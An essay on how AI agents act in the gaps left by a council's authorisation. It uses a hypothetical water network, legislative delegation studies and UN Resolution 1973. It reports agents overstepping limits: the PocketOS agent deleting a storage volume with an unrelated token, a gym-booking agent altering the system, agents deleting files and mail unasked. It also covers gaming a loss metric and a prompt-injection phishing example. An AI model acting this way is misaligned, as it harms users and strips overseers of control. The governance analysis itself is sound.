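# What an AI system may do when its governing council has not said: gaps between authorisation and action

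## What an authorisation says and what it leaves out

An authorisation is the recorded decision by which a person or a body sets an artificial intelligence (AI) system to work. It consists of a goal, any powers that come with the goal, and any prohibitions. It leaves out a great deal because nobody can list every action a system might take. The question of what the system may do in the cases left out matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take many steps toward a goal someone gave them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate written jointly by six national cyber agencies, lists the ability to accomplish underspecified objectives among the traits that distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems, so agents are meant to work from incomplete instructions. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*,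 a white paper from the AI company OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues remark that nobody wants to recount a life story to get help with a cake. To show how incomplete instructions can go wrong, they imagine an assistant that buys a plane ticket to Japan after a user tells it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake.

### Council, operator and agent

A governing council is a group of people, such as a board, committee or legislature, that jointly decides what an AI system is to do and answers for the decision. The operator is the person or team that turns the council's authorisation into instructions and settings and runs the system. The council is the system's principal, which in agency law means the person or group an agent acts for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Law Institute's definition, under which the agent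 acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Engineers use the word more loosely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts as a principal any entity whose authority or accountability bears on an action, including the operator and the software that finally carries the action out. The legal sense is more useful for a council because it keeps the focus on who is entitled to authorise an action.

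Most experiments on AI agents use a single user as the principal. An agent can ask that user what she meant, but a council may not meet again for a month, and its members may have voted for the same words for different reasons. Applying results from single users to councils therefore takes some care.

A stated prohibition is a rule in the authorisation or the instructions that explicitly forbids an action or class of actions. An unstated permission is permission to act that the system infers only because no such rule forbids the action. Whether the inference is sound depends on the default rule, which determines whether the system may take an action nobody mentioned, must not take it, or must ask.

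### An invented example: the water network

Suppose a town council runs its own water network. The council votes to have an AI system cut the network's water losses by 20% within a year. It forbids the system to raise prices, disconnect households or spend more than £2 million. The operator, a small team in the council's water department, connects the system to the flow meters, the repair schedule and the valves that control pressure. The resolution contains nothing about the pressure that fire hydrants need, because nobody at the meeting thought of it.

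Lowering the pressure is a cheap way to the target and quite an ordinary one. Leamon, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *National Guidance Document on the Provision of Water for Firefighting*, which covers England and Wales, note that many modern networks already manage pressure to reduce leaks. Engineers relate the two quantities by a formula, which *A Field Experiment Verification of Theoretical Exponent N1 for FAVAD Method* (2022) sets out:

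L₁ / L₀ = (P₁ / P₀)^N1

L₀ and P₀ are the leakage and pressure before the change, L₁ and P₁ are the leakage and pressure after it, and N1 is an exponent that varies with the pipe material and the shape of the cracks. Field studies have typically found values between 0.5 and 2.79, with a median of 1.15. At the median, and if all the losses are leaks, the system achieves its 20% reduction by lowering the pressure about 18%, without digging up any roads or spending much of the budget.

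Lowering the mains pressure leaves fire crews with less water. Doubling the pressure raises the flow from a hydrant by only about 40%, according to Leamon and colleagues, so flow is roughly proportional to the square root of pressure. An 18% cut in pressure therefore reduces the flow by about 9%. That would make little difference at many hydrants, but one outside a tall block of flats that used to give 27 litres a second would now give about 24.5, slightly below the ideal of 25 in the guidance for new blocks of that height. In a network with an exponent of 0.5, the same saving requires a 36% cut in pressure, and the hydrants lose a fifth of their flow.

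Households might never notice that hydrants are running weak, because their taps can still run acceptably. Northumbrian Water's *Water for fire fighting systems* (2015) gives the regulator's standard for domestic supply as 10 metres of head (about 1 bar) with a flow of 9 litres a minute, and adds that no similar standard exists for firefighting water. The British standard for hydrant fittings assumes 1.7 bar at the inlet.

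Something similar has happened without AI. Hansard (1998), the record of the UK Parliament, shows that an MP asked about the worries of fire services and insurers that some water companies, which then had mandatory leakage targets, were reducing mains pressure to cut leakage. The minister replied that a liaison group of the two industries was preparing a code of practice that would cover pressure. The law can also apply where the council has said nothing. In England and Wales, the Water Industry Act 1991 sets a duty, with exceptions, to keep mains with hydrants at a pressure that reaches the top storey of buildings. The resolution does not mention this duty, and the system in the example may or may not take account of it.

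### The specification gap

The specification gap is the set of actions that the system can take, that nobody forbade, and that the council would have refused had it considered them. Three sets define it. Let A be everything the system can do, F everything that the authorisation or the instructions forbid in words, and W everything that the council would accept on reflection. Then

gap = A − F − W

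where the minus sign means "leave out the members of". The water system's options fall into four groups.

| Action | In F (forbidden in words)? | In W (acceptable on reflection)? | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing leaking mains | No | Yes | Wanted, though nobody listed it |
| Raising prices to pay for repairs | Yes | No | Stated prohibition |
| Spending £2.1 million in order to finish a repair under a school | Yes | Yes | Prohibition wider than its purpose |
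| Lowering pressure until hydrants run weak | No | No | Specification gap |

The system may not overspend on the school repair until the council lifts its limit, even if the council would have approved the overspend, so the system should ask.

Of the three sets, only F is written down. An engineer could in principle list what is in A, though the list would rarely be complete. W depends on what the council would decide if it had the facts, so the operator and the system can only estimate it, and if the council is divided there may be no single answer. The gap between F and A can also widen without a vote. If the operator connects another tool, or installs a newer model that can use the existing tools in new ways, A grows while F stays the same.

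Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arrive at nearly the same construction in *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of programming agents. They call an action overeager if it lies outside the set of actions that the prompt authorised, "explicitly or implicitly", and either changes something, such as a file or a running process, or reads from a place that the researchers marked beforehand as sensitive. The word "implicitly" serves the same purpose as W. In one of their test cases, a user asks for a folder to be tidied and the agent deletes every file in it, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system, which no one had told it to spare. Their definition does not separate such a case from the breach of an express ban. That difference matters to a council because a ban, even when breached, at least shows that somebody saw the danger.

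Zhang and colleagues define the boundary differently, giving each task in their benchmark a contract that sets out the instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that fall outside the authorisation. They could list those actions because they began with 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A council writing in advance has an instruction and perhaps some criteria, but it can list only the unauthorised actions its members foresee. The researchers concede that even their lists, written with hindsight, may not cover every way in which their agents overstepped.

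Overreach is an action outside what the principal authorised, whether or not it does harm. The gap is a set of possible actions; overreach is something an agent has done, either by entering the gap or by breaking a stated prohibition. Zhang and colleagues open with a harmless case. A woman asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. The archived threads were unimportant and the deleted messages were advertisements, but she had asked for suggestions. So W has to be a set of actions, not of outcomes: she may have no quarrel with losing the advertisements and still object to an agent that deletes mail unasked. (In their tests, agents overreached in about one run in five.)

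An AI system can overreach by reading data as well as by acting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as calling an airport when the task didn't include a call, from data overreach, such as looking through a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. An agent can also err by holding back from work that the principal authorised. For example, a water system that asked the council about every valve would never overreach, but it would probably miss the target. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, accordingly treats overreach as only one kind of error.

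### Failures of other kinds

Some failures under an authorisation do not come from the gap. An agent may break a stated prohibition by taking an action in F, as when the water system disconnects forty households because their pipes leak. It may game its measure of success, as when the system relabels leaked water as water used for flushing the mains, so that reported losses fall by 20% while the pipes leak as before. It may obey an instruction that a third party has planted in the material it reads (prompt injection). The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden prompt leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Or the agent may faithfully carry out a goal that was bad from the start, as it would if the council voted to drive out the residents of a poor district by letting their water supply fail, and the system did so.

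These failures need different remedies. Better enforcement helps when the system breaks a prohibition, but it does nothing about hydrants, which no prohibition covered. Understanding the council's wishes accurately doesn't help when the wishes themselves are the problem.

Gaps in authorisation are hardest to distinguish from specification gaming, and official usage blurs the distinction. The Directorate's guidance defines specification gaming broadly, as finding shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve a goal but go against its intention or create security weaknesses. Its example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. This is a gap in authorisation because the agent does keep the system running but weakens its security, which the instruction did not mention.

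The same difficulty arose in August 2026, when an Australian man asked an agent to book him a gym class. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agent altered the gym's booking system without approval, reserved classes further ahead than the rules permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Directorate connected the case with specification gaming. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asked instead whether the man was supposed to have ruled out hacking and queue-jumping in his request, which is a question about the gap between authorisation and action. A workable way to tell gaming from a gap is to check whether the goal itself was met. Relabelling leaks is gaming because it saves no water. A real saving that leaves hydrants weak does meet the goal, but the council would have refused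 it on those terms, so the problem is a gap in the authorisation.

### How an agent gets its powers

Current agents get their powers from four sources. Instructions are text that the operator and the user give the language model. Tools are functions the model can call, such as to read a file, send a message or set a valve. Credentials are the keys and tokens that other computer systems accept as proof that a request is allowed. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands, and its settings determine when the model must ask and how much it does unattended. Only the instructions convey what the council meant. Tools, credentials and harness settings fix A, and the operator usually chooses them, often before anyone has written the task.

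An agent's access is usually wider than anyone meant to authorise, for several practical reasons. One is convenience. An agent that summarises the open issues of one software project needs only to read that project, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out, but the user's next task may be to repair the code, and the one after that may concern another project. Granting broad access at the start avoids having to set it up for each task. Another reason is that nobody is responsible for setting the agent's limits. The developer of an ordinary app can specify what it may access, whereas an agent acts on requests from a user who may know nothing about security. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task requires them. Agents can also inherit the permissions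 of whoever launches them, including privileges that an employee has accumulated over years, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), a report on a survey by the security firm Delinea. In that survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to withdraw an agent's access when its session ended.

A credential sometimes grants more access than its owner intended. In April 2026, a programming agent at the startup PocketOS ran into a login problem during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The AI Incident Database records that the agent searched the company's code and found a token in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token only to manage web domains, but all of the hosting company's tokens carried blanket permissions, so the deletion went through. This caused a 30-hour crisis for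 the company and its customers.

It is hard to say how common such excess is. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, which found that agents accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. The sponsor, 1Password, sells tools for managing credentials, and the figure relies on staff reports, so it is better evidence that an excess exists than of its size.

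Having a key does not mean the agent may use it. Surapani and colleagues treat the security question as whether the right principal authorised this particular action, for this task and in the present circumstances. In the water example, the operator might give the system an engineer's login. The engineer needs control of every valve in town for when a main bursts, but the login would give the system that control all year round.

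## How a council's vote becomes a broad mandate

The water council in the example set a target, forbade three things and left the rest to its operator. Real councils often do the same, usually for practical reasons. Members may agree on a target but not on how to reach it, their meetings are short, and the people who will do the work know more about it than the members do.

### Why members agree on ends and leave means open

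Suppose the water council has three members, all of whom want to cut losses by 20%. They could repair leaks as they appear, fit household meters, or replace old mains. Their rankings differ:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Repairs | Meters | New mains |
| Member 2 | Meters | New mains | Repairs |
| Member 3 | New mains | Repairs | Meters |

If the council votes on the options in pairs, repairs beat meters by two votes to one, meters beat new mains, and new mains beat repairs. Whichever option the council picks, a majority would prefer one of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes. A chair who wants to finish that evening has good reason to put only the target to a vote, and it passes unanimously.

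In a 1992 article, "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued from cycles of this kind that legislative intent is an oxymoron. He reasoned that some other bill could usually have beaten the one that passed, and that which bill wins depends on the agenda, so members have intentions but the legislature has none of its own. If he is right, then for many actions there is no fact about whether the council would have accepted them, only about whether each member would have.

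Many lawyers share the doubt. Manning (2015) observes that rival schools of legal interpretation agree that interpreters cannot expect to find out what Congress "actually decided" about the disputed point in a hard case. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* disagrees, arguing that groups do make decisions and that an interpreter can look for a decision's meaning in its legislative context without imagining a group mind. That approach works when the members decided something. The water council decided nothing about hydrants, so the operator has to ask what the members would have decided, which is sometimes easier to answer. All three members would probably refuse to leave fire crews short of water, whatever they think of meters.

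Councils also leave means out of resolutions because they lack technical knowledge. Bull (2025), in *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions*, argues that the US Congress can write detailed laws and often has. But Bull makes an exception for standards that require technical fact-finding, such as a maximum of 15 micrograms of lead per litre of drinking water, which Congress hardly ever sets. The exception carries some weight because the report comes from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes broad grants of power to government agencies. A minimum pressure at a hydrant is also a standard that requires technical fact-finding.

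### When legislatures write the details

Political scientists have measured how much legislatures leave open. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing the details of a bill takes legislators time and expertise, and exposes the bill to vote-trading in committee. Delegating the details to an agency avoids these drawbacks but lets the agency pursue its own aims. On this theory, legislators delegate up to the point where the drawbacks of each option balance.

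To test the theory they took 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992 and scored each for discretion, the freedom it left to the executive branch:

r = provisions that delegate / all major provisions

c = (kinds of constraint present / 14) × r

d = r − c

The 14 kinds of constraint include spending limits, public hearings, reporting duties and expiry dates. If a law has 40 major provisions, 20 of which delegate, r is 0.5. If it also has seven of the 14 constraints, c is 0.25, which leaves a discretion score d of 0.25. The average discretion score across all the laws was 0.18. Twenty-five laws scored zero, most of them on taxes, social security and the minimum wage. Some laws on defence, health research and air quality scored 0.5 or more.

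The authors explain the pattern by what legislators stand to gain. A tax break wins gratitude from a particular industry, so Congress writes tax law itself. Airline safety needs experts, earns little credit when flights are safe and brings heavy blame after a crash, so Congress prefers to leave it to an agency. Discretion was about four percentage points lower when the president's party did not control both chambers. It was higher in areas where committees held more hearings, which the authors used as a measure of complexity.

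The low average of 0.18 depends on what one counts. Epstein and O'Halloran worked from published summaries of each law's major provisions. Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, instead searched the texts of laws and a database of agencies' regulatory activity, and found some delegation in more than 99% of major laws from 1947 to 2016. The two results are compatible because a legislature can settle all the main provisions of a law and still leave an agency something to decide. These grants also differ in how open they are. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A database to track the administrative state like never before* classes 37% of more than 56,000 delegations behind federal regulations as general grants of power.

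Comparing states shows more clearly what it takes to write detailed laws. *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001) counts the words of new law that 48 US states enacted in 1995 and 1996 about medical care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. South Dakota enacted 216 words and California 277,496. The paper treats length as a rough measure of control, and two bills on managed care illustrate why. Alaska's bill, at just over 600 words, told a department to design at least two "innovative" pilot projects. The Massachusetts bill ran to more than 3,000 words and specified whom to enrol, on what conditions, and how to notify them.

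States wrote more detailed laws when the governor's opponents controlled both chambers, but only if legislators were paid more than about $11,000 a year, enough to give the job their time. Where the opposition held just one chamber, detail increased only above roughly $39,000, presumably because the two chambers had to bargain with each other first. Legislatures that could veto an agency's rules afterwards wrote about 25,500 fewer words than comparable ones that could not. The pattern did not hold in southern states, where party labels were a poorer guide to real disagreement. Bitzer's *Deciding to Delegate* found a similar effect in the welfare laws of 16 states, where more professional legislatures left agencies less discretion.

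Party conflict may matter less than these studies suggest. Lavertu (2013) went back to Epstein and O'Halloran's data and found that public attention to an issue predicted delegation far better than divided government. But Farhang (2021) finds that as the parties have polarised, Congress has increasingly designed laws to limit the power of agencies and presidents. The American figures probably also understate how broad mandates are elsewhere. Legal Planet's *Does the US Have a Delegation Problem?* (2019) reports that Canadian law delegates considerably more, and that the United States legislates in unusual detail for a wealthy democracy.

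No one has run these tests on councils that authorise AI systems, and a town council is very different from Congress. Still, most of the conditions associated with short laws are present. The members are often part-time, the subject is technical, and they expect to be able to step in later. Legislators write detailed laws because they distrust whoever will carry them out, and a council that regards its AI system as a neutral tool lacks that reason.

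### Majorities for the premises and against the conclusion

Even a careful record of a council's reasons can mislead a system that draws conclusions from it. Suppose the three members consider whether to accept reduced service, such as weaker pressure at the tap, while the system cuts losses. Two premises would together justify it: the losses are an emergency, and an emergency justifies reduced service.

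| | The losses are an emergency | An emergency justifies reduced service | Reduced service is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars had earlier noticed in courts with several judges. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure, including majority voting, can accept every combination of individually consistent views, treat all members alike and all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgements.

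A council can fall into the dilemma without noticing, because it can vote on the premises at different times. It might adopt a general policy on emergencies, declare an emergency two years later, and never vote on reduced service. A system that reads both documents will validly infer that reduced service is acceptable, though two of the three members would refuse it. The system derives this permission from what the council approved, not from the absence of a prohibition. Better reasoning would not prevent the error, because a more capable system would find and combine the two documents more reliably.

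Arguably, the system has made no error. Pettit has argued that a group that wants to be held to its reasons may have to let its votes on the premises settle the conclusion, even if most members oppose it. A council that had adopted this rule would have authorised reduced service. So whether the system overreaches depends on the council's rule for its own votes, which many councils have never written down.

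Suppose each of three members is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two premises. The pattern in the table then arises in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9%, and the figure approaches 25% as the council grows. In practice, colleagues who share a party or a briefing paper will tend to accept both premises or reject both, which makes the dilemma rarer.

### Formal and real authority

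*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A council may say it stays in charge because it can overrule the operator and the system at any meeting, but that power is formal authority. A principal who knows little about the options will usually approve what a better-informed agent proposes, for fear of picking something worse.

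In their model a principal and an agent face several possible projects that look alike at first. At least one is bad enough that anyone who knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than choose blindly. The two cannot describe the projects in a contract beforehand (the contract is incomplete), so they can only settle who has the right to choose. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal keeps the right to choose, there are three possible outcomes:

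- With probability E, the principal is informed and picks her own favourite.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed, and the principal approves his favourite.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither is informed and nothing happens.

A council might understand the options one time in ten (E = 0.1) and an AI system nine times in ten (e = 0.9). The council then has formal authority in every case but really decides in 10% of them. The system in effect decides in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and nothing happens in the remaining 9%.

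Whether that harms the council depends on how far the agent's interests agree with its own, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence and write as α, a number above 0 and up to 1. If the principal's favourite project is worth B to her, the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average. Before subtracting the cost of her own inquiries, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

With the same E and e, this comes to 0.83B if α is 0.9, but only 0.34B if α is 0.3. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both prefer the same project. The council then approves something other than its own first choice in about 8% of cases when α is 0.9, and in 57% when α is 0.3.

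Congruence also affects how much the principal inquires. Her benefit from a small increase in E is proportional to (1 − αe)B, because her knowledge is worth less if a capable agent would have chosen well anyway. That factor is 0.19B when α is 0.9 and 0.73B when α is 0.3. So it is rational for a council to inquire less into the proposals of an able system that shares its aims. But the council can act only on its estimate of α. If it believes α is 0.9 when it is actually 0.3, it will inquire about as little as a council with a trustworthy system, and will have little chance of discovering the mistake.

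Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that further reduce a principal's real authority, and most of them apply to councils. Members with too many matters before them learn little about each. When several superiors share the benefit of stepping in, each has less reason to do the work, and requiring them all to agree makes stepping in even harder. Aghion and Tirole also remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved are usually too late to do more than rubber-stamp the company's annual report. A principal who can stop a project only after it has begun, and at a loss, will do so only if letting it continue would cause a greater loss.

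One limit of the model applies directly to hydrants. In the basic version, the principal approves blindly because any project an informed agent proposes is at least harmless to her. If he might propose a damaging one, an uninformed principal can do better by withholding approval until he gives her verifiable information that rules out that project. To do this, she must suspect that some project may be dangerous, though she need not know which.

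In the model, supervision also has a drawback that may not apply to AI. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so the superior sometimes gains by interfering less. That seems right for the water department's staff. An AI system's search depends more on its computing budget and settings than on whether it expects to be overruled, so the council may lose less by supervising it closely.

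The basic model leaves out the human operator, who stands between the council and the system in the water example. Suppose the operator also understands the options one time in ten, independently of the council, and otherwise passes on whatever the system proposes. The system's choice goes through in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of cases, while the operator decides in 9%. Adding the operator lowers the system's share by only eight percentage points, because the operator is as poorly informed as the council.

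### From the minutes to the settings

Between the meeting and the first valve that moves, people rewrite the council's decision several times. In the water example the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What it contains | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A member asks whether the hospital will keep full pressure, and the chair replies that of course it will | What everyone at the table took for granted |
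| Resolution | A 20% cut within a year, with three prohibitions | The member's question and the chair's reply |
| Department's policy | A leakage target for each district, with pressure control listed as a standard method | The reasons for the prohibitions |
| Operator's prompt | Instructions to minimise measured losses, and not to change prices, disconnect households or exceed the budget | The fact that the council wanted 20% and did not ask for more |
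| Harness settings | Approval required for repair orders above £20,000, and for no other action | Any statement of purpose |

Each rewriting is sensible for its readers. A resolution has to be short enough to vote on. The department needs targets for its districts, and a language model needs instructions it can act on. The harness matches commands against rules, so its settings have to refer to things such as commands and sums of money. The chair's assurance about the hospital can therefore disappear without anyone in the chain being careless.

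The rewriting also adds things. "Water losses" becomes "measured losses", which leaves out leaks that no meter records. A 20% target becomes an instruction to minimise, so the system has no reason to stop at 20%. Most significantly, the last row lets the system turn valves without asking anyone. An engineer granted this power, which is as real as any in the resolution, while filling in a configuration file, perhaps to spare the night shift from approving every valve change. The council neither granted nor refused it, and its members would probably not recognise it in the file.

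Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the mismatch as one between levels. People authorise tasks, the settings govern single operations, and harm appears in outcomes. An approval log can therefore list dozens of approved steps without showing where they lead. In the water network, each valve adjustment may be too small to worry an engineer, even though together they leave a district's hydrants weak. Huang argues this in an essay and does not measure it, but if the argument is right, requiring more approvals, as in the table's last row, is not enough to fix the problem, because an engineer who approves every adjustment may still never see their combined effect.

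An instruction can also be lost after it has reached the system. Huang cites a researcher at Meta who told her email agent to do nothing until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting her messages in bulk. She had written the prompt herself and was there to see the result, whereas a council is separated from the prompt by several documents and mostly sees a quarterly figure for losses.

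### A human precedent: Resolution 1973

States have argued for years over a mandate with the same structure, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1973. The Council adopted it on 17 March 2011, as the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi. Paragraph 4 (reproduced by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups) authorised member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and civilian areas under threat of attack. It excluded only "a foreign occupation force of any form on any part of Libyan territory". The resolution also set up a no-fly zone and required states to report their measures to the Secretary-General. It neither authorised nor forbade the overthrow of Gaddafi.

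According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), the official summary of the meeting, ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The meeting lasted 55 minutes, but France, Britain and the United States had already been working on a text. France's foreign minister warned that there might be only hours left.

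Several members saw the gaps in the text at the time. Russia's representative complained that nobody had answered questions about who would enforce the measures, how, and within what limits. China's representative had also asked specific questions and received no answers. India's representative objected that the Council was acting on very little clear information.

Members even described the purpose differently. The American representative said it was clearly to protect Libyan civilians, and others who had voted in favour agreed that this was the sole objective. Germany's representative, explaining his abstention, said the Council intended to stop the violence and also to tell Gaddafi and his associates that they must give up power immediately.

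NATO aircraft bombed Libya for seven months, during which rebels took the capital and then killed Gaddafi. The governments leading the campaign maintained they had kept to the mandate. In a joint article in April 2011, the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. They argued that civilians would be in danger for as long as he ruled, because he commanded the troops attacking them.

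Critics replied that the states had exchanged one goal for another. The Morning Star reported that University of Oslo researchers had concluded that the resolution covered operations to protect civilians, but that operations to overthrow Gaddafi and support the rebels were illegal. In Britain, a parliamentary inquiry, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Libya* (2016), criticised the former prime minister, David Cameron, for turning a limited intervention into an "opportunist policy of regime change", as quoted in Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*. General David Richards, a former head of the British armed forces, described the change as less deliberate, testifying to the inquiry that "one thing morphed almost ineluctably into the other", according to The Nation's *The UK’s Devastating New Report on NATO’s Regime-Change War in Libya*.

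The resolution authorised measures necessary to protect civilians, so the critics are right that it did not cover removing a government for its own sake. But it gave no test for deciding when protecting civilians required removing the government, and it left that judgement to the states doing the bombing. Its one exclusion, of an occupation force, settled little. When some states put special forces on the ground, opponents regarded this as a possible breach, while others pointed out that the resolution had not mentioned special forces.

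The Council would very probably have refused regime change if someone had put it to a vote, because Russia and China each had a veto and had only just let the vaguer text through. The text may have been silent on regime change because a draft that authorised overthrowing a government would have been hard to pass, and one that expressly forbade it might have lost some of its sponsors.

One important difference is that the water council's operator has no vote. Three of the states that carried out the Security Council's mandate were permanent members, so they could veto any attempt to narrow it. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a similar problem in American government as bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves policy away from what lawmakers intended, but not so far that they can agree to overturn it. The Security Council voted to end the authorisation in late October 2011, a week after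 Gaddafi's death.

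## What silence means: allowed, forbidden or to be asked about

The water council set three prohibitions for its AI system but never adopted a default rule for unlisted actions. Without such a rule, nobody can work out whether the system may lower the pressure at night, which is not on the list.

### Weak and strong permission

It is misleading to call an act that an authority has never considered permitted in the same sense as one it has considered and allowed. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright once held that any act nobody has forbidden is permitted by definition, which would make a default rule unnecessary, but he gave up this view. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), he argues that nobody can list all possible acts, because new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change. No lawgiver could take a position on tobacco, for example,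 before people had begun to use it. Every authority therefore leaves many acts unconsidered.

Von Wright calls an act weakly permitted if the authority has not forbidden it. The act is strongly permitted if the authority's rules also cover it, which roughly means that the authority considered the act and decided to allow it. If the council had resolved that the system may lower the pressure between midnight and five, night-time reductions would be strongly permitted. Without such a resolution, they are only weakly permitted. The system would break no rule by making them, but the council has not agreed to them. Von Wright concludes that weak permissions are not norms.

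An authority can give strong permission without realising it, because a permission may follow logically from other rules it has made. But a goal implies very little permission. If the council orders a 20% cut in losses, it must be allowing at least one way of achieving the cut, but the order doesn't specify which.

Strong permissions also differ in what they require of other people. The weakest is toleration, in which the authority declares only that it will not interfere itself. If the council only tolerates night-time reductions, an engineer who dislikes them may still turn the valve back up. If the council also forbids its staff to interfere, the permission becomes what von Wright calls a right. If it orders them to fit the remote controls that the reductions require, the permission becomes a claim. A system that infers permission from silence doesn't even have toleration, because the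 council has declared nothing.

### Why somebody has to adopt the rule

The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used the same distinction in *Normative Systems* (1971) to examine the principle that what is not forbidden is permitted. Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, sets out their argument in symbols. In words, let S be all the rules that an authority has made, together with everything that follows from them. Then, for any action a:

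- a is weakly permitted if S does not contain "a is forbidden"
- a is strongly permitted if S contains "a is permitted"

If "permitted" has the weak sense, the principle means only that when S contains no ban on a, S contains no ban on a. This is true of any set of rules and gives no guidance. If "permitted" has the strong sense, the principle can be false, because S may contain neither a ban nor a permission. In this sense, the principle holds only if S includes a further rule that permits everything S does not forbid, or if the rules in S contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. Philosophers call the further rule a closure rule, and somebody has to adopt it, as with any other rule.

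An AI system can easily confuse "not forbidden" with "authorised". It correctly notes that no rule forbids lowering the pressure, calls the action permitted, and then proceeds as if the council had authorised it.

Barca describes an objection by the legal theorists Manuel Atienza and Juan Ruiz Manero that the distinction makes no practical difference, since a judge must dismiss a claim against a person whose action no rule covers, just as if that person had express permission. That may be right about defendants in court. However, Ruiz Manero and another critic, Juan Carlos Bayón, trace the judge's duty to a rule that legal systems of their own tradition happen to contain, so on their account too, a rule closes the gap. A council also wants its system to do what the council would have accepted, not just to have a good defence. Express permission is good evidence of what the council would have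 accepted, while silence is very weak evidence.

Bulygin (2002), replying to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, adds that logic alone cannot show whether a legal system is complete, so one has to look at its rules. For the water council, this means checking its standing orders and its policy on computer systems for a closure rule, which they may well not contain.

The opposite closure rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, can be logically impossible to follow. Suppose the system controls a pump and no rule permits either stopping it or leaving it running. Read literally, the closure rule forbids both, but the system must do one or the other. Von Wright solves this by limiting the rule to actions, so that refraining is always permitted. The engineers must then decide what counts as refraining. For a pump that normally runs all night, it presumably means leaving the pump on, but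 a system that has been adjusting the speed every ten minutes has no obvious way to do nothing.

A rule that permits everything not forbidden avoids this difficulty, because an authority can permit both an action and its omission without contradiction. It also needs no list of acts, so it is the easiest default to write down, though not the safest. The third default, asking, leaves the set of rules open and refers each new kind of act to someone who can rule on it.

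### Citizens, councils and companies

English law sets different defaults for private individuals and public bodies. Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the “third source” of governmental authority* (2013) quotes Mr Justice Laws, who held that private individuals may do anything the law does not prohibit, whereas a public body must have positive law to justify anything it does. The case concerned Somerset County Council, which had banned stag hunting on its land because it accepted that hunting was cruel. A private landowner could have done this for any reason. The courts ruled the ban unlawful because the council held the land for particular purposes and had decided on moral grounds outside them.

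Lawyers call an act beyond a body's powers ultra vires, a doctrine Victorian judges applied to companies as well. In 1875 the House of Lords held that a contract outside the purposes in a company's founding document was void, and that even a general meeting of shareholders could not make it valid. Five years later the judges made the doctrine more workable by holding that a body's powers include whatever is fairly incidental to them, unless Parliament has expressly prohibited it. One railway company could therefore supply rolling stock to another, although none of their Acts provided for such a contract.

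The courts have often interpreted incidental powers narrowly. In *Attorney General v Mersey Railway Co* (1907), a railway company ran buses from its station through the town, timed to meet the trains. The House of Lords held that this was not incidental to running a railway, because the buses also carried ordinary passengers for any distance. In 1991 the House of Lords held that a London council's power to borrow did not extend to interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange one stream of interest payments for another. According to Local Government Lawyer, the decision voided 592 transactions with a total value of more than £6 billion.

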